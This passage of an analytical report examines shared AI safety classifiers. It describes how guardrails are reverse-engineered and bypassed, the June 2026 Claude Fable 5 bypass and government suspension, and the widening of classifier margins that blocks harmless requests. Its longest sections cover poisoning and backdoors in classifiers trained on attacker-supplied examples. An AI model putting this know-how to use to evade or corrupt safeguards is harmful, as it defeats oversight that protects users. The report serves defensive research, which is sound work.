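Attackers without the weights or an account with the operator can still learn from a public product's answers. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the safeguards of the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They used two training sets, of 3,600 and 4,200 prompts, and up to 600 rounds of training. They report paying less than $85 in fees.

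Yao and colleagues' main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. This rate measures performance on multiple-choice questions about ethical values, not how often the imitation blocked the same requests as the original. On a more practical test, telling malicious prompts from harmless ones, the imitations were right 84% to 90% of the time and caught 74% to 85% of the malicious prompts. Imitations trained on one kind of attack and tested on another were 80% to 87% accurate.

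These accuracies compare the imitation with the correct answer, not with the chatbot's own decision. Llama Guard's scores for how harmful each system's output was give a better comparison with the original. On one set of attacks, the imitation was much more permissive than ChatGPT, scoring 0.201 to ChatGPT's 0.025. On the other set, the two were fairly close, at 0.219 for the imitation and 0.164 for ChatGPT.

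It is also somewhat unclear what the imitations copied, because Yao and colleagues trained them on the behaviour of the whole system, and a chatbot's refusal can come from a separate classifier or from the main model. Their results show that outsiders can cheaply build a rough copy of a chatbot's safety behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders can copy a particular classifier.

A rough copy of a classifier may be enough to develop a bypass that works on the original, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the two share. Angell and colleagues' experiment on chat models supports this. Attacks transferred to the target model better when they were developed on a model trained to imitate it than when they were developed on the same model before that training.

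Some attackers don't need a copy of the classifier. Researchers have shown that yes-or-no verdicts alone are enough to build an automated universal bypass against leading classifiers, meaning one that works for a whole class of harmful requests.

Vendors sometimes publish their classifiers' checks. TypeSafe AI's public guide for Jev lists four yes-or-no questions, about jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and gives a severity scale and the thresholds for review and blocking. Li and colleagues therefore assume by default that an attacker knows the questions. Publishing the list helps customers set up the classifier properly and lets outsiders test it. It also encourages customers to copy the same questions and thresholds, so a bypass found at one customer is more likely to work at the others.

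### Counting the attacks needed to break a whole population

A transfer rate describes how one attack affects other systems, but it does not show how many attacks someone would need to break most of a population of systems. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure of that number.

For one harmful request, the systemic adversarial robustness of a population of *M* models is *k*/*M*, where *k* is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the models. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks can reach the chosen share, the value is 1. Researchers then average the values over many requests.

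If all *M* deployments use the same classifier and someone can bypass it, one attack compromises them all and the measure equals 1/*M*. The table applies the measure to the 100 deployments from the previous section, assuming that every classifier can be bypassed and that each bypass works on only one classifier.

| Arrangement | Attacks to open all 100 | Robustness | Attacks to open at least 50 | Robustness |
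|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Five classifiers, 20 deployments each | 5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 100 separate classifiers | 100 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.50 |

The measure counts attacks but does not reflect how hard they are to find. One shared classifier scores 0.01 whether a bypass takes an afternoon or a year to find. Weak defences can also score highly: 100 classifiers that anyone can break in an hour still score 1.00 if each needs its own attack. The measure is therefore useful alongside an estimate of how often each classifier fails, but misleading if used instead of one.

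Calculating *k* exactly is impractical for large models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until the attacks have broken the chosen share of models. The estimate can be too high but never too low, because a better search might reach the same share with fewer attacks.

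They also prove a limit on the error. If the goal is to break *τ* models, and each search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction *α* as many models as the best possible attack would, the estimate is at most (1 + ln *τ* / *α*) times the true number. For eight models and a perfect search (*α* = 1), the limit is about 3.1 times the true number. No one can observe *α* in practice, so the formula describes how the method behaves but doesn't give a known error limit for any particular estimate.

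Their first experiment used small programs that recognise handwritten digits, in three groups of 20. In the least diverse group, the programs differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The middle group also varied the training data and methods, and the most diverse group varied the programs' design as well. The group with varied designs had clearly higher systemic robustness than the other two, and it kept its lead as the attacks grew stronger. It was also slightly more accurate, at 99.2% against 98.0% for the least diverse group, so diversity may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

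They then trained the 20 most diverse programs on labels from a single "teacher" program. This method, called distillation, is a common way to pass on a strong model's abilities with relatively little compute. After distillation, breaking 85% of the group took substantially fewer attacks, but the programs were about as hard to break individually as before, so testing each one on its own would have missed the change.

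Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues next tested language models. They estimated how many attacks it took to compromise every model in a group, averaged over 100 harmful requests. They repeated the estimate after training the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
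|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The original models already shared weaknesses. If they had shared none, compromising the six models would have taken six attacks instead of 3.26. The eight models from five developers shared fewer weaknesses. Each attack compromised about 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.8 in the mostly Qwen group. After both rounds of training, the averages rose to 2.1 for the eight models and 3.5 for the mostly Qwen group, so a common teacher removed some of the advantage of choosing models from different developers.

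Part of the fall may have occurred because further training can weaken a model's own safeguards, which would reduce the number of attacks needed even if the models had not become more alike. In a separate group of ten small models, robustness measured one model at a time fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness at the 85% level fell by 15.0%. The 5.3% fall shows that the models became weaker individually, and the larger fall in systemic robustness suggests that they also came to share more weaknesses.

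These were chat models, and no one has published the same measurement for the classifiers that AI products use. The result would matter for classifiers if their developers train them on labels from the same few large models. Two companies could then buy classifiers from different operators and find that the classifiers differ less than they expected.

### The difference between a bypass and harm

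A bypass gets a request past the classifier, but the main model may still refuse to answer it. The same bypass can therefore work equally well against the classifier in two deployments, yet do far more harm in the one whose main model refuses less often.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with the requests sent as images, which the text-only classifiers could not read. They compared two main models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The table shows the number of harmful answers per 100 requests.

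| Classifier | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 60 |
| WildGuard (text only) | 7 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 0 | 2 |

WildGuard blocked none of the requests in either system. The bypass led to only 7 harmful answers from InternVL3-8B, which refused most of the requests itself, but to 59 from Pixtral-12B, which seldom refused. The harm from a bypass therefore depends on how often the model behind the classifier refuses, as well as on how many customers the bypass reaches.

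The main model's refusals reduce the harm whether deployments share one classifier or use separate ones. Suppose the main models at 40 of the 100 deployments would refuse harmful requests even when the classifier is bypassed, so a bypass does harm at only 60. If harm grows with the square of the number of deployments harmed, and each classifier has a 5% chance of failure, the expected harm falls from 500 to 180 for the shared classifier and from 29.75 to 11.85 for separate ones. The expected harm from the shared classifier is still about 15 times that from separate ones, down from about 17 times.

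Evaluators can also easily credit the classifier with refusals that came from the main model. Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of refusal in measurements from August 2026. When their classifier blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the main model, so every refusal has exactly one source. They put WildGuard in front of the same two main models, sent harmful requests that an attacker had disguised, and varied only what the classifier received.

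| What the classifier received | Classifier's blocks per 100 | Main model's refusals per 100 | Classifier's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in a real deployment, because a classifier that received the undisguised request would not be facing the attack. It can occur in research, when a test program gives the classifier the wrong version of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that some published test programs store both versions side by side, which makes this mistake easy, but they found no other published result that it had inflated.

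In the realistic case, the main model produced more than half of the refusals. The classifier also added less protection than its share of refusals suggests, because the main model would have refused some of the requests that the classifier blocked. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests, but adding it reduced harmful answers by only 9 to 20 per 100, and the smallest of the four reductions could have been due to chance.

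A safety figure for a whole product is therefore a poor guide to how the same classifier will perform in another deployment. If a customer switches to a main model that refuses less often, many more harmful answers may get through, even with the same classifier and threshold.

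## What happened when a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards was reported?

In June 2026, a government order caused every user of Claude Fable 5, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, to lose access to it. The order came after researchers reported a bypass of the model's safeguards. The loss of access did not result from attackers using the bypass on one platform after another.

### One model behind many products

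Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers can use Mythos 5, which AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes as the same model without Fable 5's safety classifiers. Those classifiers therefore do much to keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release widely.

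According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI. A customer can have Fable 5 refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

Outlook Respawn listed thirteen places to get Fable 5 at launch, including Anthropic's own services, the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. AWS offered the model through both Bedrock, which keeps data inside Amazon's infrastructure, and a platform that Anthropic operates. Customers of all these services relied on the safeguards Anthropic had built for the model.

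Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, whichever company sold the access. CMOtech UK reports that this was meant to detect new bypasses, including attacks spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. Such records could help Anthropic monitor attacks across customers, but keeping them also means storing more private text.

### From release to suspension and back

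| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
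| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

Amazon's researchers used only prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

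The directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

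The public accounts do not establish that any attacker used the bypass to do harm. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it. Semafor could not say what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter with it. The case therefore provides little evidence about how quickly attackers would reuse a bypass in other deployments.

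The case shows that the response to a bypass can affect every customer, including those the bypass would never have harmed. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when access ended. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a warning about depending on technology that another country can switch off. A narrower order, or a few days' grace to build a nationality check, might have spared many of these users.

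The same central control let Anthropic remove the model from every platform less than five hours after receiving the directive. If attackers had been using a universal bypass to cause serious damage, a shutdown that fast could have prevented much of it. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it runs both the model and the classifier. An operator that supplies only a classifier, as OpenAI does with its moderation service, cannot withdraw the models its customers protect with it.

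### The dispute over severity

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested this and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

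Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

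David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the bypass. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

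The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. Officials said they had spent much of Friday asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's post of 30 June does not mention the alleged refusal.

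The disagreement may come partly from comparing different things. Anthropic compared the results of the bypass with what other models could produce and found no difference. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none exceeded the level of Mythos. On that view, a bypass of the most capable model's safeguards is worrying even if its first results are ordinary.

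Anthropic's tests address only part of this worry. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the report gave attackers almost nothing new. But its few examples can't show how far someone could have pushed the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's reading supports that, but both were judging only the results Amazon had already obtained.

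Testing before the release had concentrated on universal bypasses. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass within a few days of the release. Both results can be true because a narrow bypass only has to work for one kind of request.

### The safety margin

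Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. It divides cybersecurity requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. An ambiguous request, such as one to find vulnerabilities, could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic blocks the ambiguous and harmful requests, and also deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

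Anthropic gives no figures for the margin, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose harmless requests score below 0.5, ambiguous ones from 0.5 to 0.8, and harmful ones above 0.8. Suppose an attacker then finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 0.25.

| Threshold | Original scores of the requests that the new wording gets through | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no margin) | 0.5 to 0.75 | Most ambiguous requests |
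| 0.3 (moderate margin) | 0.3 to 0.55 | Harmless requests and a few ambiguous ones |
| 0.2 (large margin) | 0.2 to 0.45 | Harmless requests only |

The same wording gets the attacker nothing dangerous when the margin is large, but the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. A wording that lowered scores by 0.65 would get some clearly harmful requests through even at a threshold of 0.2.

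Anthropic sorts bypasses by how far they reach. A minor bypass reaches the margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful bypass produces a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one allows a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

A large margin makes reports of bypasses harder to interpret. Anyone who gets an answer that the classifier was meant to block has found a bypass, even if the answer is harmless. With a wider margin, the classifier is meant to block more harmless answers, so there may be more reports of bypasses but less danger from each one. Someone has to examine the answers to tell a minor bypass from a serious one, and in June the government and Anthropic did most of that work after the suspension had begun.

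### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

The figure covers one technique and does not account for unreported bypasses. Repeated attempts could also succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic adds that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

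Press coverage such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* takes the 99% figure from Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement includes the version Amazon's researchers bypassed.

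Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests found can identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. A user blocked by the new classifier may therefore get much the same help from the older model, so the fix changes little for the tasks in Amazon's report. Its value would be in preventing access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, if the technique could ever have reached them.

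Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it does not say how many more. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Because customers share the classifier, one company's finding made the product somewhat worse for programmers everywhere.

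Anthropic seems to have reduced this drawback in a later model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. A quick check of the model's internal signals runs on every request, and a second model evaluates only what that check flags. Opus 5 and Fable 5 differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better classifiers.

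The case is also weak evidence about how fast a central repair can be. Almost three weeks passed between the suspension and the return, but Anthropic does not say when the new classifier was ready, and the government had to lift its controls before anyone could use it. The suspension applied to every customer, but it lasted longer for those who had bought Fable 5 through a cloud company. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

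### Scoring the severity of a bypass

Anthropic argues that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. It is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models for defence. The proposal would score each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | A high score means |
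|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools | It would speed up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks it works for | The same technique works for many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort an attack still requires | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It is widely known and available online |

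On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on the other two, because Moussouris describes the prompts as ordinary questions, which take little skill to write or rediscover. Anthropic's post gives no method for combining the four scores, so people who agree on all four could still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. The administration would probably also have disputed the low score for capability gain, because it was concerned about the capability of the model behind the safeguards.

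For the most severe bypasses, such as those attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws.

None of the four criteria measures how many deployments a bypass exposes. Breadth counts kinds of attack, and discoverability concerns who can obtain the technique. If two bypasses had identical scores, the proposal would rate them as equally severe even if one affected a model that a single company uses internally and the other affected a model sold through thirteen services.

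This omission matters little when Anthropic ranks bypasses of Fable 5, since they would mostly affect the same customers. It matters more in an industry-wide standard, particularly for harms such as fraud that add up across many products. A fifth criterion could count the deployments that rely on the same classifier with the same or a more lenient threshold. The operator of a hosted classifier could estimate that number from its customer records, but a developer that publishes its classifier's weights would have to guess.

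## How could a shared classifier be poisoned?

Poisoning corrupts a classifier through its training data, labels or updates so that it makes new mistakes, whereas a bypass exploits a mistake it already makes. The attacker may want the classifier to block harmless content or to let harmful content through. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier err only when a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase, is present. Backdoors are hard to notice because the classifier otherwise behaves normally.

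An attacker has to use a bypass against each deployment separately, but a poisoned classifier gives wrong verdicts to every customer who receives that version. The table lists five ways an attacker could poison a shared classifier.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Which deployments receive the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to publish text that a developer will later collect | All that use a version trained on it |
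| Labels and user feedback | Work as a labeller, or accounts that can report errors | All that use the next version, and sometimes rivals' customers too |
| Attacks collected for retraining | An account at any one customer, and attacks good enough for the operator to collect | All that use the next version |
| Base model | A way to publish or corrupt a model that operators build on | All that use any classifier built on it, whoever the operator is |
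| Release channel | Control of the operator's publishing system, usually through stolen credentials | All customers of a hosted service, or those who install the altered copy |

The first three don't require a break-in, because the operator or developer already accepts material from outsiders.

### Public training data

Developers collect much of the text for language models from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of bad documents an attacker would have to plant there hardly changed as the models grew. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the number as 250 for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

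The percentage of poisoned documents is therefore a poor guide to safety. In a training set of 100 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.00025%. In a set of a billion, the share is ten times smaller, but the attacker still needs only about 250.

How well the poison lasts also depends on the behaviour it is meant to cause. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, the text it first learns from. Three of the four kinds of bad behaviour survived the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, but the fourth, answering harmful requests, survived less well.

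These experiments tested models that write text, so they apply only partly to classifiers. A classifier built on a language model could inherit a weakness from its pretraining, but it learns to judge safety mostly from a second, much smaller set of labelled examples. If that set had 69,000 examples, like OpenAI's synthetic one, an attacker who got 250 bad examples into it would control 0.36% of the set. That is a far larger share than 250 examples would make up in pretraining data, but people could check a set of 69,000 by hand.

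At least one case of poisoning has been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the repositories, and the text then let users get past the model's safeguards. The target was a chat model, not a classifier, but the attack required only one person with no special access.

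The first defence is provenance, a record of where each document came from and when the developer collected it. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can find everything it supplied and retrain without it. Limiting how much any one source can contribute also helps, provided the limit is a number of documents rather than a percentage. A cap of 0.1% per website on a set of 100 million documents would still allow 100,000 from each. An attacker can get round a limit by spreading 250 documents over many websites, so the limit works best alongside filters that look for similar documents from different sources.

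*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious samples. During training, they can favour the samples that seem most reliable. After training, they can look for signs of a backdoor or train it away, but this requires a small set of clean data that the attacker has had no chance to alter.

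### Labels and user feedback

An attacker who can't add text to the training set may be able to corrupt the labels, which tell the classifier which examples are harmful. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get data for the later stages of training from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one of those contractors. An attacker could also submit false reports of wrong verdicts as a customer, if the operator uses such reports as labels.

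In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested how mislabelled training data affects two small language models that sort computer security alerts. To a training set of 1,000 invented alerts, they added about 100 malicious alerts from a single user, all of them labelled harmless. Both models then classified every malicious alert from that user in the test as harmless.

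The clean versions of the models passed 20% and 71% of the same alerts, so the headline figure of 100% greatly overstates the effect of poisoning on one of them. Both poisoned models also had an overall accuracy of 82.7%, about what a model would score by calling every alert harmless, since 85% of the original alerts were. The poisoned models may therefore have stopped detecting malicious alerts from anyone, which would be a cruder failure than a backdoor.

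The comparison also shows why a customer could welcome a poisoned model. The two models had scored about 18% before any training on alerts, so 82.7% would look like a great improvement. That score would look suspicious next to the 96% scored by the clean version of the better model, but a customer who downloads a finished classifier usually has no clean version to compare it with.

A reward model, which scores a chat model's answers during training, does much the same job as a safety classifier. It learns from people's judgements of which answers are better. Both the TrojAI report and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describe attacks in which a few corrupted examples planted a backdoor in a reward model. The chat model trained with that reward model then acquired the backdoor.

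### False detections that rivals copied

Bad labels can also spread from one operator to another. Antivirus companies provide the clearest precedent. They have long shared information about suspicious files through VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many companies' scanners.

WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) describes a test by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The company created 20 harmless programs, made its own scanner report ten of them as malicious, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

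WeLiveSecurity belongs to ESET, a competitor that says it did not copy the detections. It reports that several of the companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one called them suspicious instead of malicious, and only in its online scanner. Krebs on Security (2015) differs in reporting that a German computer magazine made ten files, and adds that Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web had run similar experiments. The accounts agree that some companies accepted a rival's verdict without checking it.

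According to ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*, an unknown party later exploited this habit in 2012 and 2013 by slightly changing legitimate files and reporting them to VirusTotal. Several antivirus products, including Kaspersky's, then began flagging the original files. Kaspersky told Reuters that in November 2012 it had been tricked into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

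Reuters reported in 2015 that former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of running such a campaign against its rivals. According to SecurityWeek, the accusation came from two former employees, who said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky denied it. Who was responsible is unproven, but the false detections did happen, and they affected products from competing companies.

Safety classifiers could fail in the same way if operators use another operator's classifier to label their training data. A poisoned classifier would then affect its own customers first, and later the customers of the operators that copied it. An operator that treats agreement between classifiers as confirmation could also be misled, because fourteen companies that copy one verdict provide no more evidence than the first company did.

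The defence is to keep labels independent. An operator can have two people who don't know each other label each example, and include some examples with known answers to find careless or dishonest labellers. It can also treat another classifier's verdict as a reason to look at an example, but require someone to examine the content before the verdict becomes a label.

### Retraining on newly caught attacks

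Operators want to repair a classifier soon after someone finds a bypass, which means training on material that attackers wrote. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested whether an attacker could take advantage of this. They studied a method called Rapid Response, which they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. It has three steps:

1. An attack gets past the classifier, and the operator catches it afterwards, either by checking the main model's answer or through human review.
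2. A second language model writes several variants of the attack.
3. The operator trains the next version of the classifier on the variants, labelled harmful, together with ordinary requests, labelled harmless.

The second step lets the classifier learn a whole type of attack from a few examples, but it also multiplies any bad example that gets in. In the experiment, the poisoned attacks contained text meant to make the model that writes the variants produce what the attacker wanted. The attacker could not change labels or harmless examples.

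Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier. They started with 900 attacks, 300 of each of three kinds, and turned them into 3,000 variants, about 3.3 per attack. They then added 3,000 harmless requests to make a training set of 6,000 examples. To poison 1% of the set, or 60 examples, an attacker would need 60 / 3.33 = 18 poisoned attacks. Those 18 attacks poisoned at most 1% of the set, because some failed to control the model that wrote the variants.

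The attacker's share of the attack examples was 2% both before multiplication (18 of 900) and after it (60 of 3,000). But multiplication increased the number of bad examples and their weight relative to the harmless requests, which the operator does not multiply. Without multiplication, the 18 bad examples would have been less than 0.5% of the training set.

The effect would be larger for an operator with fewer examples. If it caught ten examples of a new attack and made 100 variants of each, one poisoned example would produce 100 of the 1,000 variants. Huang and colleagues warn that one input could become hundreds of training examples, though in their tests it became three or four.

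### What the poisoned classifiers got wrong

In the first set of experiments, the attacker wanted the classifier to block a chosen kind of harmless content. Classifiers retrained without poison blocked almost none of the exam questions used in the first three rows.

| Harmless content the attacker targeted | False positives on that content | False positives on similar content |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | At most 8% in four other formats |
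| Multiple-choice exam questions | 100% | At most 23% in four other formats |
| Exam questions in one subject (average of five subjects) | 78% | 5% in other subjects |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% for requests that mention Claude |

The results ranged from 98% for professional law to 47% for school biology. Attacks on econometrics also affected related subjects. In another test, the classifier blocked all the programming tasks and no ordinary conversations.

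An attack this narrow could seriously harm a few customers of a shared classifier while the rest noticed nothing. On the day of an update, the classifier might start blocking nearly all the questions from a legal advice service's users, while the school's homework assistant worked almost as before. An attacker could also target a competitor by making every product that relies on the classifier block discussion of the competitor's name.

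Huang and colleagues give less consistent figures for attacks on ordinary requests in general. In their introduction, they report false positive rates of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but in the caption to their results they give 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. The unpoisoned classifier's rate was 0.8% to 3.2%. An operator would quickly notice even a 39% rate. If the operator responded by raising the threshold, more real attacks would get through.

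The second set of experiments planted a backdoor. When the chosen feature was present, the classifier missed 96 of 100 plainly harmful requests. With a different feature, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier retrained on clean examples. The backdoor was less reliable when an attacker also disguised the harmful requests. In one version, the classifier missed between 0% and 67% of them, depending on the disguise and the exact wording of the feature.

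Removing the multiplication step would not prevent the poisoning, because the backdoor also worked when Huang and colleagues put their examples straight into the training set at the same 1% rate. The same method also put the backdoor into Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier with 86 million parameters.

The result for the two classifiers fits the finding that a model's size hardly affects how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. But it doesn't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more, because they made up 1% of the training data for both classifiers. Sixty examples are 1% of a training set of 6,000 but only 0.01% of a training set of 600,000. If the number matters more, a larger training set gives an operator little protection.

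Ordinary testing would probably have missed these backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained each classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on separate test examples of all three kinds of attack, so the poisoned versions passed the sort of test an operator might run before release.

### How much the experiment shows about real operators

Huang and colleagues retrained publicly available classifiers on a small data set, rather than poisoning a production system. They assumed that the operator would collect the attacker's 18 examples. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused. A real operator may have more data, other checks and a different model for writing variants. Before publishing, Huang and colleagues told the organisations they thought might be affected, and received approval to publish.

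Some of the attack's precision also depended on knowing what the operator's harmless examples looked like. In the experiment, the operator's examples and the attacker's text came from the same public collection of conversations. When the attacker used unrelated text instead, the attack on requests mentioning ChatGPT also blocked 48% of those mentioning Claude, up from 19%. Using a private collection would therefore make the attack harder to target precisely and easier to notice.

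Checking whether each collected attack was real did not help, because a language model classified 97% of the poisoned attacks as harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues then tried two defences meant to detect the poison itself.

The first defense used another language model to inspect every attack before it was multiplied. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean attacks and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. An attacker who needed 18 poisoned attacks to get through would have to submit about 175 (18 / 0.103), which gives the operator many more chances to spot the source. The miss rate for the hardest type was 24.1%, so about 75 would be enough. Removing the harmful part of a flagged attack often failed, leaving nothing or traces of the poison. Discarding flagged attacks would be simpler, but the operator would lose about 11 of 300 clean ones.

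The second defence was to write the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This cut false positives on legal questions from 98% to 0%. The result is encouraging, but the attacker had not adapted to the defence, and Huang and colleagues cite attacks by other researchers that have broken SecAlign. They add that a model specialised in paraphrasing might be harder to take over, but would probably write less useful variants than the most advanced general models. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from taking control of the model that writes the variants. When the poisoned examples did not attempt this, false positives on requests naming a chosen product were only 6% to 9.5%.

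### Limits, quarantine and clean tests

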